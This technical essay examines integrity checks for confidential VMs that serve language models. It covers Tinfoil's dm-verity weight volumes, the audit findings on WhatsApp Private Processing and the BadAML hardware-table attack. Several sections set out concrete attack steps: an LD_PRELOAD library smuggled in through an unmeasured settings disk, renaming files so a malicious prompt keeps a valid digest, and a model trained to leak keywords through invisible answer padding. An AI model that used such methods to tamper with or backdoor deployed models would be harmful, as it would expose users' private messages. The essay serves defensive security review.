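The host could also write the altered block's new hash into hash block 781,250, but that hash block would then fail its check against block 6,103. The host could keep correcting entries up to the top block, which must still match the root hash that the guest holds in its encrypted memory. Passing that check would require two different blocks with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to find.

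The kernel keeps hash blocks in memory once it has checked them, so it doesn't have to verify every level of the hash tree up to the root for each read. One hash block at the lowest level covers 512 KB of weights. vLLM needs no changes because dm-verity works underneath the file system, and vLLM's reads succeed or fail like ordinary file reads.

Some of dm-verity's options weaken the check. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a corrupted block but still returns it. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel verifies each data block only on the first read, so a host could send the correct block then and an altered one on a later read. According to the kernel's documentation, this setting detects only changes made while the system was off. The root hash is the same whichever options are on, so an auditor has to look for them in the guest program that sets up the volume.

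### What the checking costs

Tinfoil timed the build for three models. The last column divides size by time.

| Model | Size | Build time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB/s |

Writing the image and computing hashes takes most of the time, but the publisher does this only once per model version. The check also slows every load from disk. Tinfoil measured reads of all the model files with nothing yet in the guest's cache, so every block came from disk and was checked. On fast NVMe storage, this took about 80% longer than without dm-verity, which would turn a five-minute load into nine minutes. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model answers at full speed. Operators who leave a server running for weeks will barely notice the delay, but those who swap models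 as demand changes will face it at every swap.

Tinfoil expects an improvement from Linux 6.19, in which dm-verity can hash two data blocks at once on processors that support it. Biggers, who wrote the change, reports up to 98% more hashing throughput on x86 processors. Throughput for uncached reads rises less, by roughly 35%, because reading from disk also takes time, and he warns that this figure "jumps around a lot". If Tinfoil's servers saw the same 35% gain, the extra loading time would fall from about 80% to about 33%.

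### Signed files and weights inside the system image

Model publishers already have a simpler way to protect their files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in a model, including settings and tokenizer, and signs the list. NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue this way since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs one command to check the files against the signature.

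A successful check covers only changes made before it. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) notes this and advises customers to verify again just before they load the model from disk into memory. That is sensible when the customer controls the disk, but in a confidential VM the disk belongs to the host, which is the potential attacker. The verification command reads all 554 GB, finds every hash correct and exits. When vLLM then reads the files again, the host can return different bytes. Running the two steps back to back doesn't help much, because the host sees every read request and can change the data it returns between them.

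The guest could avoid a second read by keeping the verified copy in its encrypted memory. But Tinfoil's example configuration gives the guest 65,536 MB for a 62.6 GB model, so a full copy would leave little room for anything else. dm-verity checks the bytes as they are read for vLLM to use, and checks a block again if the guest has to refetch it from disk.

Unlike Modelwrap's root hash, a signature identifies the publisher. In the scheme from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the same kind of certificate that Tinfoil uses for its releases ties the signature to a developer or a training job. Modelwrap checks its downloads against checksums from Hugging Face, which also supplies the files, so someone who controlled the site could replace both. A packer could detect this by verifying the publisher's signature before building the image. The root hash would then protect the verified files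 on every read.

dm-verity can also require a signature on the root hash itself. With that setting alone, the guest would accept any volume that the key had ever signed, including last year's weights, which is the weakness secure boot has with old kernels. Tinfoil's configuration file names one root hash and leaves no such choice.

Building the weights into the guest's system image instead would protect them just as well, since that image needs its own integrity check anyway. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* permits encrypted weights either in the image or on separate storage. Tinfoil prefers separate volumes because it uses one guest image for many models. With separate volumes, a driver update doesn't require writing another 554 GB. They also let an outside auditor rebuild the public system image when a customer's weights are private, which would be impossible if the image contained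 those weights.

### What the root hash leaves open

The root hash identifies the bytes of the weights, and it can be computed for bad weights as well as good ones. If a publisher trained a hidden behaviour into a model, or uploaded altered weights under a familiar name, Modelwrap would deliver those weights intact. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness either. Its paper gives the example of an organisation that refuses models in the pickle format, in which a file can run code when a program loads it. A company using Modelwrap would need a similar rule, because a malicious pickle file can pass dm-verity's checks.

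Users learn even less when the weights are private. A company can pack its own fine-tuned model and publish only the root hash, and Modelwrap can also encrypt the volume. Users can then tell that they get the same model every day, but they can't rebuild it or find out what it is.

Tinfoil says that a matching root hash means the guest "is running exactly those weights". dm-verity can't support that claim on its own, because it checks only the bytes read from disk, not what vLLM does with them. vLLM can convert weights to a lower precision as it loads them, so a server could read the full-precision file and still run the quantised model that the user wanted to avoid. A modified server could also read the right weights, discard them and answer with a smaller model hidden in its container image. Tinfoil's configuration file partly covers both cases, because it holds vLLM's arguments and the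 container's digest, and changing either alters the launch digest. To rule out quantisation, a user has to read the arguments and know what that version of vLLM does by default, as well as compare root hashes.

The server then copies the weights to the GPU. dm-verity doesn't check that copy, so it can't detect a memory fault or an attack that changes the weights there. Users depend on the GPU's own protection until the server stops, which may be weeks after the last disk read.

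Modelwrap also works only because weights don't change while the server runs. For programs that need to save data, Tinfoil offers its container customers encrypted volumes that a guest can write to. Tinfoil says it protects their contents against tampering, but not against a host that restores older sectors or an older copy of the whole disk. Suppose a program stores a list of cancelled access keys on such a volume. The host could copy the disk, wait until the program cancels a key, and then restore the copy. The old data is genuine, so it decrypts correctly and the cancelled key works again.

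Even authenticated disk encryption doesn't stop a host from restoring old data. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) explains that Linux's default disk encryption lets a host restore pieces as small as 16 bytes. Authenticated encryption stores a tag with each sector to expose changes, but the host can restore the old sector and its old tag together. A hash tree could detect the swap if the guest knew the latest root hash. However, that hash changes with every write, and a guest that restarts loses the copy in its memory and can't trust one stored on the host's disk.

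Red Hat currently sees no good way to prevent the attack in Linux. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) found that some existing defences work only for certain applications, and propose one in the device mapper, the part of Linux that includes dm-verity. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) presents REBOUND, a system that controls which versions of programs, settings and data a guest may use, and reports little slowdown in a test on software deployment in GitLab. A model volume needs neither defence, because the configuration file already contains its one correct root hash and an older set of weights fails the first check.

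## WhatsApp Private Processing: settings loaded after the measurement

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. Some features, such as summaries of unread messages, need a language model that is too large for a phone and has to see the plain text. Meta built Private Processing to run these models in confidential VMs on servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and it promises that even Meta cannot access the messages.

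Meta publishes the software and owns the hosts. A hostile host here means one controlled by a Meta employee who abuses access to the servers, or by an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

A user's phone connects to a guest called the orchestrator. The orchestrator forwards the messages to other guests, which run the models, and checks those guests' attestation reports on the user's behalf, as Tinfoil's router does.

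### Meta's boot chain

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the boot in five steps:

1. AMD's security processor computes the launch digest, which covers the boot firmware, kernel, initrd and kernel command line.
2. The guest starts the initrd only if it matches a hash that the digest covers.
3. The initrd checks the root file system against a SHA-256 hash stored inside the initrd. The root file system holds the operating system and two programs of Meta's own, a package loader and an attestation agent.
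4. On servers with a GPU, the guest checks the GPU's signed evidence and shuts down if the check fails.
5. The package loader brings in the application containers. The attestation agent verifies their hashes and adds the evidence to what the guest sends to the phone.

Confer puts the hash of its root file system on the kernel command line, whereas Meta puts it in the initrd. Either place works because the launch digest covers both.

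To decide whether a measurement is acceptable, Tinfoil's client SDK fetches the expected measurement for the release and compares the two. WhatsApp instead relies on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that keeps a transparency log for Meta. Meta submits the hash of each release to Cloudflare, which logs it and returns a signature. The guest sends this signature to the phone with its report, and the app checks it with a built-in Cloudflare key. The signature shows that Meta has logged the software, but not that anyone has examined it.

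### Two reviews before launch

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the system before launch, and Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, and returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes. They had the source code and access to running hosts and guests. They assumed the attacker was a Meta insider with physical access to the servers, and they tested guests with modified hypervisors, altered settings disks and altered initrds.

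| Severity | Fully fixed | Partly fixed | Left unresolved | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

Meta gave a written reason for each of the eight findings it left unresolved. Of the eight high-severity findings, three concern how the phone checked AMD's reports, one concerns GPUs whose evidence nobody verified, and one concerns hardware tables that the host passes to the guest. A sixth is that the app didn't check which of Cloudflare's logs for Meta a signature came from, so an engineer could have registered a malicious guest image in a test log that nobody watched. The app now accepts only named logs. The other two are finding 13, about a settings disk, and finding 18, about the boot firmware.

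A second security company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on its own review in the first half of 2025. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, list 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and had not yet fixed one low-risk finding. One of the most notable findings was that the guest set up any network card the host offered, so private data could have left through a connection the guest didn't need. The guest ran the measured software, but that software accepted something from the host that no measurement covered. Finding 13 has the same cause and worse consequences.

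### A settings disk that could run code

The measured root file system is the same on every server of a given kind, but each server has its own address and certificates. In the version that Trail of Bits reviewed, the host supplied these details on a small virtual disk. Before the main server program started, a script in the guest copied specific files from this disk into the guest's file system. These files included network names, clock settings, TLS certificates, AMD's certificate for the chip and Cloudflare's signatures.

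Some of these files could not have been part of the measurement. Cloudflare signs the launch digest, and adding that signature to the guest image would change the digest. The chip's certificate differs from server to server. A guest can still accept both safely if it checks their signatures. But WhatsApp's guest neither measured the disk nor validated it as a whole.

One file on the list, `tw_start_main`, set environment variables for a service that carried the guest's telemetry, or data about how the system is running. Environment variables are named text values that a program receives when it starts. The variable `LD_PRELOAD`, which developers use for debugging, names a library (a file of program code) that Linux loads into the program before its usual libraries. The service ran as root, the account with full control of the guest, so anyone who could set `LD_PRELOAD` could run code with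 the same control.

Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta engineer with access to the host could have used this:

1. The engineer prepares a settings disk with a malicious library on it, and names that library under `LD_PRELOAD` in `tw_start_main`.
2. The guest boots with the genuine firmware, kernel, initrd and root file system. Every check passes, and the launch digest is correct.
3. The script copies both files into the guest. The library needs a name that the copy list allows, and the list allows any file ending in `.json` in the folder for Cloudflare's signatures. The script doesn't look at the contents, and Linux ignores the ending when it loads a library.
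4. The telemetry service starts before the main server program and loads the library as root. The library replaces the main program with a copy that leaks messages through the logs.
5. A phone connects, verifies the report and sends its messages.

The report in the last step is accurate, but it describes the guest's memory at launch, before the script read the disk. dm-verity protected the root file system in this design, but it doesn't detect the attack either, because the copied files went into a writable layer, not onto the read-only disk. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that this layer covered the entire root file system.

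The guests with GPUs had the same weakness in a different service. Hess and colleagues rated the severity high and the difficulty medium, which on their scale means an attacker has to write an exploit or know the system in depth.

### File names with a line break in them

Finding 14 concerns the copying script, which collected the names of all files on the disk that matched the copy list, wrote them one per line, and passed the result to rsync, a standard copying tool. Linux allows line breaks in file names. If a name had one in the middle, rsync read it as two names and looked for two files. The part before the break could match the approved pattern while the part after it named a file that was not on the list.

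The damage was limited because the list's only wildcard, a symbol that stands for any text, covered the file name and not the folder. A file name can't contain a slash, so the text after the line break couldn't name a folder. The extra file could only land in the top folder of the guest's file system and couldn't replace a system program in a subfolder. The auditors therefore rated the finding informational. They warned that if a developer later put a wildcard in the folder part of a path, the host would be able to overwrite such programs, including the shell that runs the guest's scripts.

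The script also followed links, which are files that point to other files, and copied whatever they pointed to. A malicious disk could contain a link with an approved name that pointed to the guest's private TLS key, and the script would copy the key to a place from which it might end up in the logs.

Meta fixed both problems. The script now rejects links that lead outside the copied folder. It also separates file names with the null character, which Linux doesn't allow in a file name, so one name can't be read as two. Meta also removed the wildcards from the copy list.

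Blocking the attack in finding 13 required limiting the environment variables. Removing the wildcards alone would not have stopped it, because the script checked names but not contents. An attacker could have stored the malicious library under any fixed name on the list.

### Whether a filter can replace a measurement

Meta added a filter that lets the settings file set only a fixed list of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Because a value can't contain a slash, it can't give the path to a file in another folder.

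Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a 2026 blog post, describes the fix as a limit on characters plus an explicit check for dangerous variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`. The fix review instead describes a list of permitted names, which is stronger because it also blocks dangerous variables that nobody thought to forbid. For example, `LD_AUDIT` also loads a library into a program, and `BASH_ENV` can make the Bash shell run an extra script first.

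Even so, the filter is weaker than a measurement. If the launch digest covered the settings, only one value of each variable would produce the logged digest. The filter permits up to 50 characters from a set of 65, so the host can choose from more than 10^90 values. The fix is sound only if the programs that receive these values handle every permitted value safely, and someone has to check this again whenever the programs change. The launch digest is the same whichever value the host picks, so an auditor can't use it to tell what the guest received.

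The filter also can't distinguish a correct value from a wrong one in the right format. This is a serious problem for the guest's clock. In the audited version, the host supplied the clock program's settings, and no filter can tell from the format whether a date is today's or last month's. Cloudflare's signatures on guest images now expire after three weeks, so an orchestrator whose clock is a month behind could accept an outdated model server. Meta therefore authenticates the time. According to the October 2026 white paper, the guest gets a signed timestamp from a time server when it boots, then counts forward with an AMD counter that the hypervisor can't influence.

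Measuring everything isn't practical either. If the digest covered each server's address and certificates, every server would have a different digest and need its own log entry. Researchers would then have to work out which differences among thousands of entries mattered. A strict filter is a reasonable choice for a server's address.

A guest could also record the settings it accepted. On Intel TDX, the boot script could extend a run-time register with the settings file's hash before using the file. AMD has no such register. An AMD guest can put a hash of its settings into the report data that AMD leaves free, but the guest's software chooses that data for each report, so code that has taken control of the guest can supply the hash of harmless settings. An AMD guest therefore has to block dangerous settings before they take effect.

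Meta still passes unmeasured files to its guests and describes two channels for doing so. One closes before the guest receives its first request, and the other stays open for files that need refreshing, such as the list of revoked software. Either the program that uses a file or a diagnostic service validates it before the guest copies it into memory. Meta also states that every "security-critical" artefact from outside has a measurement and its own log entry. This protection depends on Meta classifying each file correctly. Few people would have called the file in finding 13 security-critical, because it held settings for a telemetry service.

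### Boot firmware from an internal store

The attack in finding 13 works even when the measured software is genuine. Finding 18 is about whether anyone could tell that it was. At the time of the audit, Meta's engineers compiled the OVMF firmware by hand, and the deployment process fetched the file from an internal store. No automatic build connected the file to its source code. A single developer with access to the store could therefore replace the firmware without a second person's review or a lasting record.

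Hess and colleagues give an example in which such a developer changes OVMF to compare only the first 4 bytes of the initrd's hash with the measured table, instead of all 32. This changes the launch digest, so the developer makes the change alongside a legitimate update to the guest image, when everybody expects a new digest. Meta approves the digest and Cloudflare logs it.

The developer then needs a malicious initrd whose hash starts with the same 4 bytes as the genuine one. A SHA-256 hash behaves like a random number, so the chance that all 4 bytes match is 1 in 256^4, or 1 in 2^32. The developer can add unused bytes to the malicious initrd and keep changing them until the first 4 bytes of the hash match. The table shows the average effort, assuming a computer that tries ten million versions a second.

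| Bytes that OVMF compares | Average number of tries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^32, about 4.3 billion | 7 minutes |
| 8 | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 58,000 years |
| 32 | 2^256, about 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^62 years |

The size of the initrd hardly affects how long each try takes. SHA-256 processes a file from front to back in 64-byte blocks, so if the unused bytes are at the end, the developer can save the intermediate result and redo only the last step each time.

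To use the forged initrd, the developer starts a guest with the altered OVMF and leaves the genuine initrd's hash in the measured table. The launch digest then matches the logged one. The host delivers the forged initrd, and the altered OVMF finds four matching bytes and starts it. Murik and Franke's design relies on OVMF to catch this substitution. The rest of Meta's chain fails too, because the initrd checks the root file system and a forged one can skip that check.

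Reviewers would have had little chance of noticing the altered firmware, because it behaves exactly like the original when the files are genuine. In the machine code, the only difference could be the number of bytes to compare. Outsiders could have used a reproducible build to see at once that the logged version didn't match the source. Without one, they would have to find that number in the binary.

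The auditors judged the system by a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. They concluded that the system as first reviewed didn't meet this standard, because one engineer could have added code that even Meta's security staff would probably never find.

Meta has partly resolved the finding. It now either builds the guest's binaries from version-controlled source code or lists their checksums in version-controlled files, and it keeps records that link each binary to its build. According to the October 2026 white paper, changes also need review by more than one person. These measures make the attack much harder for one engineer acting alone, but they give outsiders less assurance about Meta as a company, which runs the build system and keeps the records. When the auditors checked the fixes, outsiders could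 not fully reproduce the guest images, and Trail of Bits still describes full reproducibility as challenging in its blog post. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that users have to trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into any component that isn't open source.

Meta has also replaced OVMF with a much smaller firmware based on stage0, from Google's open-source Project Oak, mainly in response to the finding on hardware tables. Smaller firmware is easier to review, but Meta modified stage0 to take in the hashes of the kernel, initrd and command line from QEMU. The auditors' example exploits the handling of these hashes, so reading Google's source code alone would not rule it out. NCC Group's review covered the modified version.

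### Deployment errors and the inputs a guest accepts

Trail of Bits attributes the problems to gaps in implementation and deployment, which it expects other systems to repeat, rather than to "fundamental flaws in the TEE model". A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected environment such as a confidential VM. Findings 13 and 14 support the company's view, because AMD's processor measured what it was designed to measure and Meta fixed both problems by changing software in the guest.

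But the design of confidential VMs makes such errors likely. They run operating systems written for ordinary virtual machines, which trust the host to supply disks, network cards, settings and the time. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's guest kernel included a driver for a PCI switch that the guest did not appear to need. A malicious host could have plugged in an imitation of that device and fed data to the driver. They also found that the guest could still reach QEMU's fw_cfg interface after boot. Meta now restricts the ports that the kernel can use and has removed the guest's network interfaces, so it has fewer inputs to measure or filter.

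Trail of Bits also recommends negative testing, which means deliberately giving a system bad input to confirm that it refuses it. A test that added an unexpected variable to the settings file could have exposed finding 13. But negative testing would almost certainly miss the altered firmware in finding 18. If a tester changed the initrd at random and checked that the guest didn't boot, firmware that compares only 4 bytes would pass in all but about one of 4.3 billion attempts.

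## WhatsApp Private Processing: checks on model files and other late-loaded artefacts

The settings disk is only a small part of what a Private Processing guest loads from its host after AMD's processor computes the launch digest. The guest also loads model weights, system prompts (instructions that the model receives with each request), containers with the server programs, and caches. Meta calls all of these "artefacts". When Meta announced the system in April 2025, it promised that any attempt to weaken the protection would make the system "fail closed or become publicly discoverable". For artefacts, this means the guest has to refuse any file that Meta hasn't logged, and outsiders need a way to notice a harmful file that Meta has logged.

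Meta releases its models and its guest image separately, so the launch digest doesn't identify the model. The guest accepts a model if Cloudflare has signed the model's hash recently enough and under the right label. Tinfoil instead puts the root hash of the weights in a measured configuration file.

### How an artefact reaches the guest

The October 2026 version of Meta's white paper describes the process:

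1. Meta archives the artefact and submits its hash to Cloudflare under a namespace, a label for one kind of artefact. Models go under `prod.pc.predictor.llm`, for example, and prompts under `prod.pc.orchestrator.prompt`. There are twelve namespaces in all.
2. Cloudflare logs the hash and returns a signed statement, which Meta calls a transparency proof. It contains the hash, the namespace, the time and an epoch, a number that rises by one with each signature.
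3. Before the guest starts, the host puts the package, a manifest (a list of expected hashes) and the proof in a shared folder.
4. As the guest starts, its package loader copies the package, hashes it, and compares the hash with the manifest and the proof.
5. When a client connects, the attestation agent bundles the proofs for everything the guest has loaded. It puts the bundle's hash in the part of AMD's report that is free for the guest's own data.

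The package loader copies a container before hashing it, so the host can't change the file between the check and its use. Tinfoil uses dm-verity to prevent the same problem. The guest loads its container only once, at boot, so Meta has to restart the guest to run another version.

Meta writes that the loader reads its manifest from the root file system, which the launch digest covers, but also that the host supplies a manifest with each package. The proofs have to show which container version is running, because different versions can run on the same guest image and the launch digest can't always distinguish them.

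Those proofs are only as reliable as the guest software that collects them. Hess and colleagues reviewed Meta's plan for containers and warned that a malicious container could break out, take over the guest and put false container hashes in a report that AMD's processor would still sign. The reviewers advised Meta to refuse to load any package without a valid proof, so that even a package built for such an attack would have to appear in the log.

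### Expiry and revocation

| Artefact | How long Cloudflare's signature remains valid |
|---|---|
| Models | Months |
| Guest base image | Weeks |
| Revocation list | 24 hours |

Meta chose these periods to suit how often it updates each artefact. It releases a new base image every week to include kernel fixes, but updates models irregularly.

The revocation list names unexpired artefacts that clients must reject, such as one released by accident. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and the guest includes the list in its bundle. Clients accept a list for 24 hours after Cloudflare signs it, so a hostile host can delay a revocation by almost a day by withholding newer lists. The list also offers little protection against Meta, which decides what goes on it.

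Six findings from the 2025 audit concern this system of checks.

| Finding | What went wrong | Severity | Status after the fix review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Model files could contain code | Informational | Resolved |
| 19 | Hashes left out file names | Low | Unresolved |
| 20 | Nobody checked the namespace | High | Resolved |
| 21 | Proofs never expired | Informational | Resolved |
| 23 | The server started after a failed check | Low | Resolved |
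| 27 | Log entries had no cryptographic link | Informational | Unresolved |

### A failed check that stopped nothing

In the audited version, the service `verify_bt_artifacts` checked the proofs for models and prompts, and the service `start_main` ran the main server. systemd, which starts services on most Linux systems, managed both. The check's settings file contained the line `Before=start_main.service`, which makes systemd run the check first and then start the server, whether or not the check succeeded.

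To make the server depend on the result, a developer has to add `Requires=` to the server's file or `RequiredBy=` to the check's file. Meta's developers had written `RequiredBy=start_main.service`, but systemd doesn't act on that line directly. An installation tool has to turn it into a link on the disk. Meta's image builder, antlir2, didn't do this, so the running guest lacked the dependency even though the file showed it.

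Hess and colleagues altered an artefact so that its hash no longer matched. The check printed an error and failed, but the main server still started normally. A host could have used this to supply weights or prompts that Meta had never logged, and the user could not have detected it.

Meta added the missing dependency, and the auditors confirmed that the server no longer starts after a failed check. They also recommended altering each type of artefact in tests to confirm that either the boot or the client's check fails. Trail of Bits later wrote that such negative testing could have caught many of the audit's findings. It would have caught this one, since changing a single byte of a model file was enough to expose it.

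### File contents without file names

An artefact can be a folder with several files. To compute a folder's digest, Meta hashed the contents of each file, sorted these hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the result. Meta did not hash the file names themselves.

Hess and colleagues give the example of a folder with two prompts, one for long conversations and one for short ones. The table shows their example and adds a direct swap for comparison. H stands for SHA-256.

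| Folder | First file | Second file | Input to the final hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | `summarize_long_conversations.json`: LONG PROMPT | `summarize_short_conversations.json`: SHORT PROMPT | H(LONG PROMPT), H(SHORT PROMPT) |
| Renamed | `ignored.json`: LONG PROMPT | `summarize_long_conversations.json`: SHORT PROMPT | H(LONG PROMPT), H(SHORT PROMPT) |
| Directly swapped | `summarize_long_conversations.json`: SHORT PROMPT | `summarize_short_conversations.json`: LONG PROMPT | H(SHORT PROMPT), H(LONG PROMPT) |

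The first two folders have the same digest, even though in the second the orchestrator would use the short prompt for long conversations. The direct swap changes the digest because it reorders the hashes, so an attacker has to choose new names that keep the contents in the same order.

The renamed folder has no file for short conversations, which might cause an error. An attacker can avoid this if the logged folder also contains a spare file, `aaa.json`, which holds a malicious prompt and comes first alphabetically. The attacker renames the malicious prompt to the long-conversation filename, the long prompt to the short-conversation filename, and the short prompt to `zzz.json`. The contents stay in the same order, so the digest matches, and the orchestrator finds both files it expects.

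In the attack the auditors describe, a Meta engineer adds a spare file to a folder of genuine weights. Reviewers give the spare file little attention because the guest doesn't seem to use it. The engineer then renames the files so that the guest loads the spare file as model weights.

The audit's executive summary lists this finding as resolved, but its detailed results list it as unresolved and include Meta's reasons. Meta replied that private artefacts can't run unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder while it considers longer-term measures. Meta's reply addresses the most serious version of the attack, in which the spare file contains code, but not the version with a malicious prompt, which needs no code.

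The auditors recommended packing each folder into a single archive and hashing the archive, so that the digest covers the file names too. Modelwrap's root hash already covers them because it covers a whole file-system image.

### A correct hash on a file that runs code

The audited servers loaded weights with `torch.load`, a PyTorch function that reads Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which can call other functions. As with Modelwrap, a hash check doesn't help if the file was already malicious when Meta logged it.

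Reviewers might not spot the program either. At the time, Meta planned to show model files only to security partners under a non-disclosure agreement. Hess and colleagues also point to recent attacks that hide code in model files or run it only under certain conditions.

PyTorch has a safer loading mode, `weights_only`, which accepts only the kinds of object that weights need and has been the default since version 2.6. Files in the safetensors format contain no instructions to run. Each file has a header with the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. Meta has moved its servers to vLLM, which it now uses with safetensors.

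The format doesn't cover everything the model server loads. One of Meta's namespaces is for an "LLM runtime kernel cache". These kernels are small programs that run on the GPU, and a cache of them normally holds compiled code. Meta says its private artefacts contain no code, which can be true only if it lets researchers inspect this cache. Meta's list of artefact types doesn't mention caches.

### Test logs and old releases

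The audited system did not check the namespace, so it accepted guest images, models and prompts from an unwatched test log, where an engineer could have registered altered weights. The orchestrator could also connect to the wrong kind of guest without detecting it. If it sent a request to the guest that screens the model's output, a hostile host could redirect the request to the guest that writes summaries.

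Hess and colleagues noted that Meta's first fix, a list of trusted namespaces, still let a client accept any trusted type of guest, even one it had not asked for. The current white paper describes a stricter rule, under which each service has its own policy and the phone accepts only the orchestrator's namespace.

A namespace shows what kind of artefact a file is, but not whether it is the latest version. In the audited system, proofs never expired, so an engineer could have brought back an old guest image after researchers published a flaw in it. Hess and colleagues rated this informational in their audit, whereas Bakos Lang and colleagues named it among the three most notable findings in theirs. The second judgement seems more reasonable, since a client that accepts every old release gains little protection from a security update.

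Hess and colleagues suggested that proofs should eventually last only 24 hours, with Meta republishing every artefact daily. Meta chose to have proofs last weeks for images and months for models, and relies on the revocation list for urgent cases. A host can therefore keep using an old model after Meta has released a better one, until its proof expires or Meta revokes it.

A hostile host could also try to get an expired artefact accepted by giving the orchestrator the wrong time. Meta authenticates the guest's clock and also has the phone send its own time with each request. The orchestrator uses whichever time is later, so setting its clock back does not work.

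### A log that can change its history

All of these checks assume that everybody sees the same log. Cloudflare signs and timestamps each epoch, but in the audited design nothing in an epoch tied it to the previous one. Hess and colleagues describe how Cloudflare could exploit this. It could give researcher A one hash for an epoch, then give researcher B a different hash for the same epoch when B later downloads the log's history. Both signatures would be valid, and A and B would find the difference only if they compared that epoch.

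Comparing every epoch is tedious. The revocation list alone needs a new signature every three hours, or 2,920 a year. The auditors proposed linking the epochs with a hash:

`D_new = SHA256(D_old, T_new)`

Here D is the digest of the log and T is the new entry. This is the extend operation from measured boot, applied to a log. If researchers A and B have the same latest digest, they must have the same history, so they need to compare only that value. Cloudflare could still keep two chains and show one to each researcher, but a single comparison would expose this. For the longer term, the auditors suggested an append-only hash tree (Merkle tree) or an existing system such as Sigstore.

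Meta replied that an attacker would need the cooperation of two separate companies, and that future versions would let people verify the log cryptographically instead of trusting any one party. Its October 2026 white paper calls the log "append-only", but a footnote describes it as "a simple log maintained by a third party" and not a Merkle tree. If the epochs still have no cryptographic link, outsiders have only Cloudflare's promise that the log is append-only.

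The auditors rated the finding informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of their review. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not WhatsApp's users, so users ultimately depend on Cloudflare's fear of damaging its reputation.

Users can have WhatsApp record a report of each request, including Cloudflare's signature, the namespace and the epoch, though this is off by default. If Cloudflare later rewrote that epoch, a user with the report would have a signed statement that contradicts the public log.

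### What a hash of unpublished weights tells a user

Meta releases guest images and other programs to researchers it considers eligible, usually when it updates the service. But it may hold back an image that contains a security fix under embargo, typically for up to 90 days. When the auditors checked Meta's fixes, images expired after three weeks, so an embargoed image could go into service and expire before any researcher saw it.

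Model weights and system prompts stay private indefinitely. In 2025, the auditors described outside companies reviewing both under non-disclosure agreements. The current white paper says only that Meta maintains the weights and prompts internally.

As with Tinfoil's private models, the hash still shows whether the model has changed. It also commits Meta to particular files. If a court or a leak later revealed the weights, anyone could check them against the log, subject to the problem with file names. If Meta used an openly published model without changing its files, an outsider could hash the public copy and look for a match.

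The hash doesn't show how large the model is, how Meta trained it or what instructions are in its system prompt. It is also weak protection against a special model being served to a few targeted users. Researchers could examine a suspicious program if Meta logged it, but a suspicious model would appear only as another hash in the list, which looks like a routine update. WhatsApp's anonymous routing separately makes it harder to send one person's messages to a chosen server.

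Weights can also leak information without containing code. Finding 16, which the auditors rated low and Meta has not resolved, describes an attack in which engineers train a model to give a much longer answer when messages contain certain keywords. The extra length is invisible characters, so the user doesn't notice it. The answer is encrypted, but anyone watching the network can tell from its length that a keyword appeared. The model still has a correct hash and a valid proof. The auditors recommended padding answers to hide their length. Meta replied that the attack is sophisticated and would reveal little about users it couldn't identify.

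Web search gives a private model or system prompt a more direct way to leak messages. When a request needs current information, a model in the guest writes a search query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The guest sends this query as plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each user prompt, so a model with a harmful system prompt could send out up to 500 characters of a private conversation each time. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, but the text might reveal it. Users can turn web search off. They can also read the exact queries in the app, which shows them more about this risk than the system prompt's hash does.

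## BadAML: hardware tables from the host that run as code in the guest

The guest kernel in a confidential VM needs a description of the hardware before it can use a second processor core or a GPU, and that description usually comes from the host. Part of the description is program code, which the kernel runs with access to all of the guest's memory. On AMD servers, the launch digest doesn't cover this code, so a host can run its own program inside a guest that passes attestation.

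### Descriptions that contain programs

ACPI, the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface, is the standard way for firmware to describe a computer's hardware to the operating system. The firmware leaves a set of tables in memory, some containing plain data in a fixed layout and others containing AML (ACPI Machine Language). AML is a bytecode, a compact form of program that other software carries out one instruction at a time. It lets an operating system control hardware, for example to shut the machine down, without knowing the details of each hardware model.

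The Linux kernel contains an interpreter for AML. Meyer explains in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (2026) that AML can express any computation and can read and write memory at any address. A table can also define a device with an initialisation routine, which the kernel runs during boot. Whoever supplies the table can therefore run code in the guest without any help from inside it.

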